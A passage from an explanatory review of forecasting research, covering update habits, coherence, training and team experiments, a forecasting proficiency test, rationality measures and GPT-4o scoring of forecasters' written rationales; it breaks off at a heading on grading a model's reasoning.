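The researchers then averaged each measure over all of a person's questions. In the table, consistency is the correlation between a person's results on two random halves of the questions.

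| Habit | Average | Correlation with Brier score | Consistency | Related traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update frequency | 2.0 per question | −0.32 | 0.98 | More political knowledge, more open-mindedness |
| Update size | 20 points | 0.49 | 0.79 | Lower fluid intelligence |
| Reaffirmation rate | 19% | 0.03 | 0.83 | Lower fluid intelligence |

People who made large revisions were less accurate. This was not an artefact of measuring both on the same questions, because larger updates on one half of the questions still correlated 0.45 with lower accuracy on the other half. The correlation for update frequency is weaker than the earlier −0.49. Atanasov and Himmelstein attribute the difference to different seasons and slightly different rules for including forecasters.

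The 0.03 for reaffirmation understates a small effect. People who updated often also re-entered old forecasts often (the two correlated at 0.51), so the benefit of updating masked the harm of reaffirming. Among people who updated equally often and by equal amounts, the model of Atanasov and colleagues predicts a Brier score of 0.35 for someone who reaffirms 1% of the time and 0.37 for someone who does so 37% of the time. The same model predicts 0.33 for someone whose revisions average 10 points and 0.39 for an average of 31 points.

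Forecasters who updated often logged in more, clicked on more news links and knew more about politics beforehand. Those who updated in small steps did not consume more news, but they had higher fluid intelligence. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that update frequency reflects how much information people process and update size reflects how well they process it. That is a reasonable guess, but the coefficients are small (0.18 for knowledge and 0.12 for open-mindedness with frequency, and −0.14 for fluid intelligence with size). The 0.12 is some evidence that open-minded people update more often, which the earlier two-year data had barely shown.

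### Small steps and jumps

Imagine two forecasters, Ana and Ben, who follow the same news and estimate the chance that a prime minister will lose office within twelve weeks. Ana looks up how often prime ministers lose office in a twelve-week period and starts at 10%. Ben has just read about a scandal and starts at 40%. After three weeks, some members of the governing party call for a leadership vote. After six, they fail to get enough support, and then the story fades.

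| Weeks | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 10% | 40% |
| 4–6 | 15% | 70% |
| 7–9 | 10% | 20% |
| 10–12 | 5% | 5% |

Ana and Ben each make four forecasts and finish at 5%, but Ana's revisions average 5 points and Ben's average 32. If the prime minister survives, Ana's average score is 0.02 on the doubled scale and Ben's is 0.35. If the prime minister falls on the last day, Ben has the better score, 1.00 to Ana's 1.62. Ana's forecasts score better on average as long as fewer than about a third of prime ministers in this position fall.

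Ana's advantage begins with her first forecast, and the same was true in the tournament. People who start close to the right answer have less need to revise their forecasts. A one-standard-deviation difference in update size was associated with a 0.12 difference in the standardized score of people's first forecasts, but only a 0.04 difference for their last forecasts.

Taking small steps is therefore a sign of accuracy, not a way to achieve it. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been smaller or larger. Shrinking the revisions made scores up to 4% worse, and enlarging them by 20% to 30% made scores 0.3% better. If Ben had made every revision 30% smaller, his final forecast would have been 15.5% instead of 5%, closer to his poor first forecast.

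They also compared people's movements with a benchmark from probability theory. If a forecaster's probabilities are right given what she knows, she can't predict which way she will move next. It follows that her squared changes, including the final jump to 0% or 100% when the answer is known, should on average add up to:

*p*₀ × (1 − *p*₀)

where *p*₀ is her first forecast. Ben's 40% allows for 0.24, and his changes add up to 0.365 if the prime minister survives. Ana's 10% allows for 0.09, and hers add up to 0.01. The rule holds only on average, so a single question can't convict Ben. Over many questions, though, the half of the forecasters with larger revisions exceeded the benchmark by 0.074, while the half with smaller ones exceeded it by 0.006.

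People updated their forecasts slightly too little by the first test and too much by the second. Both results can be true, because a forecaster can make changes and later reverse them, yet still end up slightly short of where the final forecast should be.

Forecasters who made frequent, small revisions did best. Their Brier score was 0.292 on questions the researchers had not used to classify forecasters, compared with 0.432 for those who made large, infrequent revisions. Better discrimination accounts for 0.119 of the 0.140 difference, and better calibration for the other 0.021.

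It is unclear how far this pattern extends beyond slow-moving politics. On questions where something did change, or where the deadline was irrelevant, update size did not reliably predict accuracy, although only 165 people had answered enough of these questions for the analysis. Atanasov and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold in sport or drug trials, where news arrives in a few large pieces. One tournament question asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

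### A tournament in which updating did not help

In the student research poster *Utilizing Correlational Analysis to Identify Traits of Successful Forecasters*, Liu, Clark and colleagues found no relationship between how much people updated their forecasts and how accurate they were. The poster covers the first year of the Human Progress Forecasting Tournament, in which participants predicted levels of non-state conflict, US poverty, infant mortality and carbon dioxide. They first answered alone, then saw other people's predictions and reasons and could change their answers. The amount they changed had a correlation of between 0.00 and 0.01 with their error a year later.

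This is weak evidence against the earlier findings. Few participants changed their answers, so a correlation would be hard to detect, and the poster doesn't give the number of participants. The study also measured a different kind of updating. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project who returned to a question after a month could use a month of news, while participants in this study saw only other people's opinions and had one chance to use them. If frequent updating helps mainly by bringing in new information, it should help much less in this design.

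Liu and colleagues also found that people who gave wider ranges around their best estimate were less accurate, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.30 between width and error. They had expected the opposite, since a wide range might indicate flexibility. The result doesn't necessarily reflect poor judgment, because someone who knows little about infant mortality ought to give a wide range and expect a larger error.

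### Coherence

Researchers can also check a person's probabilities against one another before anyone knows the outcome. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, for example by adding up to 100% across all possible answers. Suppose someone gives the three candidates in an election chances of 50%, 40% and 30%, a total of 120%. The nearest coherent set is about 43%, 33% and 23%, and its distance from the original set is one measure of incoherence.

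An incoherent forecaster loses accuracy and gets nothing in return. On Brier's version of the score, where lower is better, correcting the forecasts improves the score by 0.013 whichever candidate wins. The score falls from 0.500 to 0.487 if the first candidate wins, from 0.700 to 0.687 if the second wins, and from 0.900 to 0.887 if the third wins.

The gain is small, however, and a coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Someone who gives the third candidate 98% and the other two 1% each is coherent, but scores 1.94 if the first candidate wins. Coherence only requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another, which is possible without knowing anything about the election.

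Even so, people whose probability judgments are coherent, meaning that they fit together, tend to be more accurate. Atanasov and Himmelstein report results for a separate test of this coherence, the Coherence Forecasting Scale. Scores on its 9-item version correlated −0.39 with the Brier score, on which lower is better, and scores on its 18-item version correlated −0.50. In the same study, the correlation for the Berlin Numeracy Test was −0.28. Atanasov and Himmelstein also cite a study by Tsai and Kirlik in which errors of coherence correlated 0.68 with errors of accuracy.

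Correcting the incoherence in a forecast, as in the election example, would usually improve it too little to explain correlations this large. More likely, people who notice that their probabilities don't add up also handle evidence carefully or are better with probabilities. The Good Judgment Project can't help settle this because its website forced each person's answers to add up to 100%.

### Experiments on training and teams

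None of these studies randomly assigned people to update often, revise in small steps or keep their forecasts coherent, so nobody knows whether adopting those habits would make someone a better forecaster. The only causal results in the tournament evidence on people come from the Good Judgment Project's experiments, which randomly assigned training and teamwork.

In its first year, the project divided 1,593 people among nine combinations of training and teamwork (Mellers et al., 2014). Some received no training, and the rest took a module of about 45 minutes on either imagining different scenarios or reasoning with probabilities. People worked alone, alone but able to see the distribution of others' forecasts, or in teams of up to 25 that could discuss the questions online. In the second year, the project kept only the probability training and the teams, and compared them with no training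 and working alone.

The probability module taught people to look for comparison classes (sets of similar cases that give a starting probability), average several estimates, use statistical models where they existed and watch for common biases. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of Iraq before the 2003 invasion. About 3 in 18 Middle Eastern countries (17%) had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. US intelligence analysts judged Iraqi weapons programmes highly probable, with no recorded discussion of any such rate. They may have had good reasons to go far above 17%, but starting from that figure would have required them to state those reasons.

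Chang and colleagues followed the training experiment for four years. The table gives average Brier scores, on the doubled scale, for people with and without probability training.

| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

If the scores follow bell curves, the average trained person did better than about 73% of untrained people in the second year and 61% in the fourth. That is a good result for less than an hour of instruction, and the effects lasted a nine-month season. In the model of Atanasov and colleagues, training had about as large an effect as 1.5 standard deviations of fluid intelligence.

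One weakness is that Chang and colleagues left out people who had forecast on 30 questions or fewer. In three of the four years, this left fewer trained than untrained people. If the training drove away less committed people, the remaining trained group would look better even if training hadn't improved anyone's forecasts. Dropout probably doesn't explain the result, because the 2014 analysis kept almost everyone from the first year and still found an effect of training.

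Teams had a larger effect. In the combined two-year data, working in a team correlated −0.30 with the Brier score, and training correlated −0.17. The second year's scores show how the two worked together:

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
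| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Both effects remained after Mellers and colleagues controlled for how often people updated and when they made their first forecast, so forecasting later doesn't fully explain either one. But a team member's score depends partly on her teammates, who shared news and argued with her. Teams also received advice on working as a group. In the first year, people who worked alone but could see the distribution of others' forecasts scored between the teams and the other solo forecasters, which suggests that some of the benefit comes just from knowing what other people think.

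The superforecasters in the last row of the table were selected as the top 2% of first-year forecasters, so that row is not an experimental result. Their scores combine existing skill with whatever their elite teams added. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for ordinary teams.

### How training works, and whether judgment is a trait

Trained people made 12% smaller revisions on average. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller revisions explain 29% of the effect of training on accuracy, with a range of 9% to 55%, and that more frequent revisions explain 17%, though that share could be zero. The experiment shows that training caused smaller revisions, but the link between smaller revisions and accuracy is only a correlation, and the simulation suggests that artificially shrinking revisions does harm. A more natural reading is that people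 who start from a comparison class, like Ana, start closer to the truth and so have less to correct.

Data from the fourth year fit this reading. Trained forecasters could tick a box for each principle they had used, and comparison classes were the only principle significantly associated with better accuracy. But the forecasters chose when to use comparison classes, and may have used them on easier questions.

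Practice alone did little to improve accuracy; Chang and colleagues found that returning forecasters were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. This is some evidence that practice doesn't explain why the link between Raven scores and accuracy faded during the tournament, although returning forecasters and newcomers may have differed in other ways.

The benefits of training and teamwork disappeared when Schuler and colleagues penalized days without a forecast. Apparently, training and teamwork improved the forecasts people made but did not make people more likely to have a forecast in place on a given day.

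Good judgment can be stable enough to call a trait and still improve with training. Apart from a small effect in the first year, Chang and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of training depended on a person's ability, so training could raise everyone's accuracy without changing their ranking much. But a forecaster's score also depends on her working conditions. The researchers assigned training and teams at random, and in the two-year data these predicted accuracy about as well as intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together. An employer who compares the score of a candidate from a good team with that of one who worked alone may mistake the team's effect for the candidate's ability.

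## Tests built to find good forecasters

Finding superforecasters by track record is slow. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe the standard method as asking thousands of people 100 or more questions that resolve over the next six to nine months, then picking the top 2%. Few organisations can wait that long, and some questions they care about won't resolve for years. A test such as Raven's matrices takes minutes, but in the Good Judgment Project it explained only about 5% of the variance in accuracy.

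*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that takes candidates one hour and explains 75%. It combines short cognitive tasks with real forecasting questions, so organisers can't score the forecasts until the events have happened. In the main study, the last survey took place a month before the outcomes.

### The cognitive tasks

The main study had 1,194 participants and seven weekly surveys, five of which included forecasting questions. The participants' average age was 43 and 64.5% were women, whereas the Good Judgment Project's volunteers were mostly men with university degrees.

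*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) lists the cognitive tasks, which produced 20 scores. Many of the tasks were familiar from earlier tournaments, including pattern puzzles, number sequences, and tests of numeracy and cognitive reflection. Others were closer to the reasoning that forecasting requires.

One of these tests measures denominator neglect, the habit of judging a proportion by its top number alone. A typical item might offer a prize for drawing a winning bean from one of two bowls. The small bowl has 1 winning bean out of 10, and the large bowl has 8 out of 100. The small bowl is the better choice (10% against 8%), but the large one tempts many people because it has more winning beans. A forecaster makes the same mistake if they hear that there were eight coups last year and don't ask how many governments could have fallen.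 The task is therefore closely related to base-rate sensitivity, which means taking account of how common something is in general.

Another task measures Bayesian reasoning, or how well people revise a probability when they see new evidence. For example, one bag of chips might be 70% red and 30% blue, and another 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws chips from it, putting each one back. Before the first draw, the chance that it is the mostly red bag is 50%. The chance rises to 70% after one red chip and to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%, after a second. A blue chip would then bring it back to 70%. Researchers can calculate the correct probability after each draw, so they can measure whether people revise their estimates too little or too much. They can't do this in a tournament, because nobody knows how far a forecaster should have moved on a given day.

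### The forecasting questions

One forecasting question asked for the closing value of the US dollar against the Russian rouble on 31 May 2024. Participants gave five values, called quantiles, rather than a probability. They thought the outcome had a 5% chance of being at or below the first value, a 25% chance of being at or below the second, and so on for 50%, 75% and 95%. A forecaster who answers 84, 89, 92, 95 and 101 thinks there is a 50% chance that the rate will be between 89 and 95.

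The researchers scored these answers with the S-score, on which lower is better. In its standard form, an estimate for quantile *q* (0.95 for the highest of the five) receives this penalty:

- *q* × (outcome − estimate), if the outcome is above the estimate
- (1 − *q*) × (estimate − outcome), if it is below

If the rate ends at 97, the forecaster's top estimate of 101 adds 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 to her penalty. If it ends at 105, the same four-rouble miss adds 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, because she had said a rate that high was unlikely. As with the Brier score, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Raising the top estimate by one rouble increases the penalty by 0.05 if the outcome is below it and reduces it by 0.95 if the outcome is above it, so her expected penalty is lowest when she sees a 5% chance of an outcome above her estimate.

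In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues divide each error by the historical standard deviation of the series, so that errors in roubles can be compared with errors in percentage points. If the standard deviation of an exchange rate is ten roubles, a miss of five roubles counts as half a unit.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared this format with the more common one, in which people divide 100% among ranges such as "80 to 85" and "85 to 90". The researchers used five sets of six questions.

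| | Probabilities for ranges | Quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of a six-question set | 0.06 to 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.76 |
| Correlation between accuracy in the first and last surveys | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Variance in that accuracy explained by the three surveys in between | 17% | 66% |

The quantile format did much better than the range format. In simulations, Zhu and colleagues found that the range format gives good and mediocre forecasters similar scores when the outcome is close to what people expected. When the outcome is a surprise, only poor forecasters who put an extreme probability on the range that had looked wrong can get a perfect score. Quantile errors have no upper limit, so wildly inaccurate answers stand out.

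However, some wild answers came from participants who misunderstood the format and gave five numbers that fell instead of rising, or that rose and then fell like a bell curve. People who misread the format every week are consistently inaccurate, which raises the test's reliability without making it a better measure of foresight. This problem would matter less to an employer screening the general public than to one choosing among analysts who all understand the question.

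### What the 75% consists of

Either part of the test could explain much of the 75% on its own. In the main study, Merkle and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.67 between a combined score on the cognitive tasks and forecasting error, so the tasks alone explain about 45% of the variance. Earlier quantile forecasts alone explain 66%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the two parts largely measure the same differences between people. Taken at face value, the tasks add about nine percentage points to what the forecasts already explain. They would add more if the one-hour version has fewer forecasting questions than the 18 used to calculate the 66%.

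The 75% is also close to the limit set by noise in the scores. Two six-question sets correlated at 0.58, which implies a reliability of about 0.73 for the twelve questions together. No predictor can be expected to explain more than about 73% of the variance in such a score, because the rest is noise. Either the 75% was corrected for noise, or the researchers measured accuracy more reliably than these twelve questions do. An organiser who judges people by a dozen forecasts should expect a somewhat lower figure.

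The cognitive part predicted forecasting error about as well in a new sample. Merkle and colleagues first ran a pilot with 170 people recruited on Facebook, in which scores correlated −0.71 with forecasting error. About eight months later they scored the 1,194 new participants using only what the pilot had shown about each task, and the correlation was about −0.67. For the forecasting part, the researchers had decided in advance to use the three middle surveys to predict accuracy in the first and last. This tests whether the result carries over to other questions, but not whether it carries over to other people. It also covers only a few weeks, and in the Good Judgment Project people's accuracy was much less consistent between seasons than within a season.

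Even −0.67 is far stronger than the −0.23 for Raven's matrices in the earlier tournament, partly because combining 20 scores removes much of the noise in any one of them. The participants probably also varied more in ability, since they didn't need a degree, and they all answered comparable sets of questions instead of choosing their own. Every question also concerned a quantity with a past record, such as an exchange rate or food prices. Skill at number sequences and probability puzzles should help more in forecasting these than in forecasting whether a president will lose power.

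### Would it find superforecasters?

The developers also gave the test to superforecasters identified in earlier tournaments. Two-thirds of them scored above the 75th percentile, so a cut-off there would have excluded the other third.

If 20 of 1,000 applicants would turn out to be superforecasters, keeping the top 250 would retain 13 or 14 of them and raise their share from 2% to about 5%. A later tournament would then be much cheaper to run, but the organiser would still need it to identify the superforecasters.

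*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* also reports that the top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as the superforecasters did. The test's short format may explain this. Superforecasters updated their forecasts far more often than other people did, and they can't benefit from that on a test that asks for a single answer. A less likely explanation is that such skill is ten times as common as the top 2% of a tournament suggests.

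### Choosing the next task

The full set of cognitive tasks took about 103 minutes in the pilot, and Merkle and colleagues wanted to know how much of it an organiser could drop. Their method comes from item response theory, which places people and questions on one scale. For a question with a right answer, Setti and colleagues give a common version of the model, in which the probability of a correct answer is:

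*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the person's ability, with 0 as the average, and *b* is the question's difficulty. The question's discrimination, *a*, is how sharply it separates people whose ability is just above *b* from people whose ability is just below it.

If two questions both have *a* = 1.5, a person of average ability has a 50% chance on the one with difficulty 0 and a 5% chance on the one with difficulty 2. An examiner would learn little by giving her the hard question, because she will almost certainly get it wrong. In the model, the amount learned from a question is called information, which for such questions is *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*). The easier question provides 0.56 units about her and the hard one 0.10, so an examiner would need five or six hard questions to learn as much. For someone with an ability of 2, the two values are reversed. Information adds up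 across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total.

An adaptive test uses this to decide what to ask next. Merkle and colleagues treated each whole task as one question, scored anywhere from 0 to 1. Everyone starts with the task most informative about an average person. The program then estimates the person's ability from the result, picks the unused task most informative at that level, and repeats. It can also rank tasks by information per minute, which favours short ones. Raven's matrices are among the most informative tasks but take 11 minutes, while cognitive reflection and denominator neglect take two or three.

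The researchers tested this on the 146 pilot participants with complete data by feeding the program their existing answers in the order it chose. It chose the denominator neglect task first, and that task alone had a correlation with forecasting accuracy above 0.5, ignoring signs. Doubling the testing time from half an hour to an hour raised the correlation from about 0.60 to 0.67, and results levelled off at around that point.

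Fixed selections of tasks did about as well in the pilot:

| Tasks | Time | Correlation with accuracy | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection, denominator neglect (two versions), Berlin numeracy, vocabulary, number sequences | 17 minutes | 0.61 | 37% |
| The same, plus Raven's matrices and a test of abstract reasoning | 38 minutes | 0.67 | 45% |
| All tasks | 103 minutes | 0.70 | 49% |

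Tailoring the test to each person gained little because the program chose nearly the same order of tasks for everyone. Merkle and colleagues suggest that organisers could use a fixed list instead, made up mainly of denominator neglect and cognitive reflection if the test lasts ten minutes. The larger problem is that most of the tasks are more informative about people of below-average ability. This makes them better for screening out weak forecasters than for finding superforecasters, which requires telling good forecasters from excellent ones.

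Setti and colleagues applied item response theory to the forecasting questions themselves. In their model, a person's ability determines how widely their errors spread. Suppose a question has a discrimination of 0.5 and an average forecaster's errors on it have a spread of 1. The spread is then 0.61 for someone one standard deviation above average in ability and 1.65 for someone one standard deviation below.

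The model measures that spread around the expected forecast, not the true outcome. If the rouble does something nobody foresaw, everyone's error shifts by the same amount, and the shift counts as a property of the question. A person gets the highest score by matching the expected forecast. This method removes a good deal of luck from the scores, and since the outcome hardly affects them, an organiser could in principle calculate them before the month ends. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe simpler methods based on the same principle, which score people by their distance from the crowd's forecast. The drawback is that someone who rightly disagrees with everyone else loses points.

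### Is rationality separate from intelligence?

Psychologists were trying to measure good thinking separately from intelligence before anyone built a test for forecasters. In 2007 Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff published the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery, and Merkle and colleagues included three parts of it in their study. The first tests whether people's choices change with the wording, for example when a treatment that "saves 200 of 600 patients" is instead described as one under which "400 die". In the second, people apply a stated rule for choosing between products. The third tests whether their risk estimates are consistent. For example, the chance of an accident this year can't exceed the chance over the next ten years.

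The Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, by Stanovich, West and Toplak (2016), is broader. Its roughly 20 subtests cover framing, anchoring, probability, financial literacy, superstition and belief in conspiracies. They also cover ratio bias, the mistake that the denominator neglect task measures.

Stanovich argues that intelligence tests miss rational thinking because they measure people at their best. Test-takers know they should try hard, whereas much everyday thinking is automatic, and a clever person may never stop to check it. In support, he reports that many reasoning biases correlate weakly or not at all with intelligence. Most of his participants were university students, however, and their narrower range of intelligence would have weakened these correlations. This makes the near-zero correlations less striking, although Leech, Yagudin and Grilo (2023) say in *Rationality,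 superforecasting, and other psychometrics* that it makes them more so.

The main evidence against Stanovich is that scores on the full version of his own test correlate 0.695 with a composite measure of cognitive ability, so intelligence accounts for almost half of the variance in scores. Ritchie objected in 2017 that nobody had shown the test to predict important outcomes better than IQ alone. Leech and colleagues agree. They looked through the papers that cite the test and found no further work on its psychometric properties.

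A test that correlates at 0.7 with IQ can still be useful if the half of its variance that IQ doesn't explain predicts something. Leech and colleagues note that IQ correlates about as strongly with reading comprehension, which schools have good reason to test separately. In a 2011 study by Toplak and colleagues, the Cognitive Reflection Test explained an extra 11.2% of the variance in performance on reasoning-bias tasks after controlling for IQ, executive function and thinking style. But this shows only that scores on one set of puzzles predict scores on another. Superforecasters also had only a small advantage on a task that asked which facts they would need to test a hypothesis. Among superforecasters, 41% chose a correct pair of facts, compared with 36% of ordinary forecasters and 32% of undergraduates.

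*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* comes closer to meeting Ritchie's objection, because its outcome measure is how accurately people forecast real events. Base-rate sensitivity and Bayesian reasoning predicted that accuracy even after the researchers controlled for traditional measures of intelligence.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because those measures are noisy. In the pilot, Raven's matrices and denominator neglect correlated at 0.58. Suppose that both tests measured intelligence equally well, and that intelligence was the only ability that mattered for forecasting and correlated 0.70 with accuracy. Raven's matrices alone would then explain 28% of the variance in accuracy, and both tests together would explain 36%. Denominator neglect would seem to add eight percentage points beyond intelligence, even though it measured nothing else. Controlling for several intelligence tests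 at once reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The pilot correlations also give little support to the idea that rationality is a single, separate ability. If it were, tests of it should correlate more with one another than with Raven's matrices. Denominator neglect and Bayesian reasoning correlated between 0.40 and 0.48 with each other, but between 0.45 and 0.58 with Raven's. The three parts of the decision-making battery correlated on average 0.30 with one another and 0.42 with Raven's. With 170 people these differences are uncertain, but they fit a simpler account, in which forecasting depends on general intelligence and a few specific probability skills that people may be able to learn.

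None of this tests Stanovich's claim about everyday thinking, since people taking a one-hour test know they should concentrate. Months of tournament records are closer to the kind of thinking he meant, because they show whether someone bothered to return to a question after the news changed.

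## Written reasoning as a sign of judgment

The Good Judgment Project encouraged its tournament forecasters to explain their forecasts, and over four years they wrote 424,764 explanations, or rationales. If these contain signs of good judgment, an organisation could assess a forecast on the day it arrives, without the forecaster's test results or track record. The same method might work on the reasoning that language models write.

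Researchers first tried programs that count certain kinds of words, such as words about emotion or the future, and connectives like "however", which suggest that the writer has weighed opposing views. In 2022 a team led by Christopher Karvetski trained a program to recognise comparison classes in rationales. Its results were among the best text-based predictors of a forecaster's accuracy, but extending this approach to dozens of other reasoning habits was impractical.

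Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a language model to look for sixty such habits at once.

### From a paragraph to a score

The analysis included each person's first rationale on a yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. The minimum length removed stock phrases such as "Affirming prior forecast", which appears more than 37,000 times. This left 55,463 rationales, with a median length of 35 words.

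The researchers described each of the sixty patterns in plain language and predicted whether it would go with better or worse forecasts. They then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each rationale with the question, the date and the forecaster's probability. The model scored every pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). Scoring all the rationales cost about $400.

Suppose the question is whether a prime minister will resign within five weeks, and a forecaster answers 3% with this invented rationale:

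> He will not resign. Only about one prime minister in fifteen has left office this soon after a scandal, and parliament is in recess for three of the five weeks.

The rationale uses a comparison class and accounts for the time left, and its tone matches the low probability. But "will not" counts as extreme confidence, so all four patterns might get a 2.

A regression then combines the pattern scores into a single text score, which is the forecast's predicted accuracy. Accuracy here means the recent crowd's Brier score minus the forecaster's, so higher is better. Both Brier scores are on the 0-to-1 scale, and the recent crowd is the median of the eleven forecasts before this one. The weights below come from the study, but the distances from the average are invented.

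| Pattern | Standard deviations above average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and rationale align | 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.0115 |
| Extreme confidence | 1.5 | −0.019 | −0.0285 |
| Statistical reasoning | 2.0 | 0.001 | 0.0020 |
| Timing | 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.0015 |

The contributions add up to −0.0135. An average rationale has a text score of −0.045, so this one gets about −0.059 if it is average on everything else. The overconfident opening lowers the score more than the other three patterns raise it. Patterns that often occur together split the weight between them, so statistical reasoning may still be useful despite its tiny weight.

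The regression gave weights to only 19 patterns. The researchers had already dropped ten others that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales, including breaking a problem into parts and assessing how reliable a source is. To keep the test fair, they fitted the weights on four fifths of the questions and used them to calculate text scores for rationales on the remaining fifth, then repeated this until every rationale had a score.

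The design favours the new method because GPT-4o was given the probability as well as the words, while the older programs were given only the words. The pattern with the largest positive weight can't be scored without the probability, so some of the text score's success may come from that number rather than the words.

### What the text score predicts

| Correlation with accuracy | One forecast | A forecaster's season |
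|---|---|---|
| Text score | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Older text methods | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The text score explains about 4% of the variance in the accuracy of single forecasts and 26% of the variance between forecasters. The gap is mainly due to luck, which can't be predicted from a rationale.

Averaging scores over many forecasts removes much of this luck. Suppose skill accounts for 5% of the variance in the scores of single forecasts and luck for the rest. Even a perfect measure of skill would then correlate only √0.05 = 0.22 with the accuracy of one forecast. Over 20 forecasts, skill would account for (20 × 0.05) / (1 + 19 × 0.05), or 51%, of the variance in the average score, and the correlation would rise to 0.72.

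The two columns also measure different things. A forecaster's accuracy over a season covers the whole time each question is open, so it rewards people who update their forecasts, while the single-forecast measure doesn't. The text score also probably gives some people credit for the team they were in. Agreeing with a teammate had one of the largest positive weights in the forecaster regression, but people who worked alone had no teammates to agree with, and teamwork itself improved accuracy.

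Of the 36 patterns with a clear relationship to forecasters' accuracy, 34 went in the direction the researchers predicted. Better forecasters cited verifiable facts, reasoned concretely and mentioned the time left. Weaker ones relied on gut feeling, oversimplified, looked only for confirming evidence or wrote in vague generalities. Surprisingly, people who complained that a situation was too complex to forecast were slightly more accurate (0.12). Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of rationales and statistical reasoning in only 19%, so most people explained why something might happen without considering how often similar events occur.

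The text score is better at finding weak forecasts than excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by text score. Average accuracy rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. Among forecasters, accuracy kept rising at higher scores, though most of the gain was again at the bottom. An editor could use such a score to decide which forecasts need a second look, but not to choose the best analyst in a strong team.

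### Track records and human readers

The researchers also compared the text score with other signs of skill across pairs of adjacent seasons. They fitted the score's weights on one season and applied them to rationales from the next. The table shows average correlations with accuracy in the later season, ignoring whether they were positive or negative.

| Measure | One forecast | A forecaster's season |
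|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Update size | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Text score | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Older text methods | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The figures in the right-hand column should be read with some caution. The 0.70 is well above the season-to-season correlation of about 0.45 that Atanasov and Himmelstein found. One likely reason is that Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they had answered, and people who answer many questions one year often do so the next. The text score in this column also took account of how many questions a person had answered, so the 0.55 doesn't come from the text alone.

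A text score is still attractive because it is available early. Measuring update size requires several forecasts on the same question, and measuring past accuracy requires months of results. The researchers used text scores to choose ten of the first thirty forecasts on each question. Choosing people with good average scores improved the combined forecast, but choosing individual forecasts with good scores helped little, especially when the forecasts were combined with a median, which already limits the influence of a few bad ones.

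People who read forecasts usually judge the reasoning for themselves. In the tournament's last season, forecasters on a parallel platform rated the usefulness of others' rationales, using a checklist from the project's training. Across 5,190 rationales, their average ratings correlated 0.07 with forecast accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the text score. When the comparison was between forecasters instead of single rationales, the correlations were 0.40 for the ratings and 0.50 for the text score. That comparison covered the 141 forecasters with enough rated rationales, and the difference could be due to chance.

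The raters gave longer rationales higher scores. The square root of the word count correlated 0.62 with their ratings but −0.03 with accuracy. They gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, the strongest sign of inaccuracy in the data. Disagreement among raters doesn't explain their poor result. Two raters' scores correlated only 0.33 on average, but each rationale had about eleven ratings, and their average has a reliability of about 0.84. A more plausible explanation is that the raters, unlike GPT-4o, did not see the probability.

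### New questions and trained forecasters

GPT-4o's training data could have included the outcomes of questions from 2011 to 2015, which might have led it to find more bias in rationales for forecasts that proved wrong. Karvetski and colleagues therefore applied the old weights to 42,809 rationales from a new study, whose questions resolved in summer 2025, after the model's October 2023 knowledge cutoff. The new study had different forecasters, who gave quantiles instead of probabilities.

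The correlations fell only slightly, to 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, which is good evidence that the text score doesn't depend on remembered outcomes. This time human readers did better than the text score on single forecasts, at 0.19, but worse on forecasters, at 0.33. They again rated longer rationales higher, so this preference does not always make them do worse than the text score.

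None of this shows that writing better rationales makes people forecast better. The project's randomized training experiment partly tests that. Among newcomers in the last three seasons, the 214 trained people used more statistical reasoning and more facts than the 199 untrained people, but the two groups were almost equally accurate, at −0.12 and −0.13 on the standardized scale. A small benefit could have gone undetected, and earlier analyses of the same experiment did find one.

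### Grading the reasoning of a model

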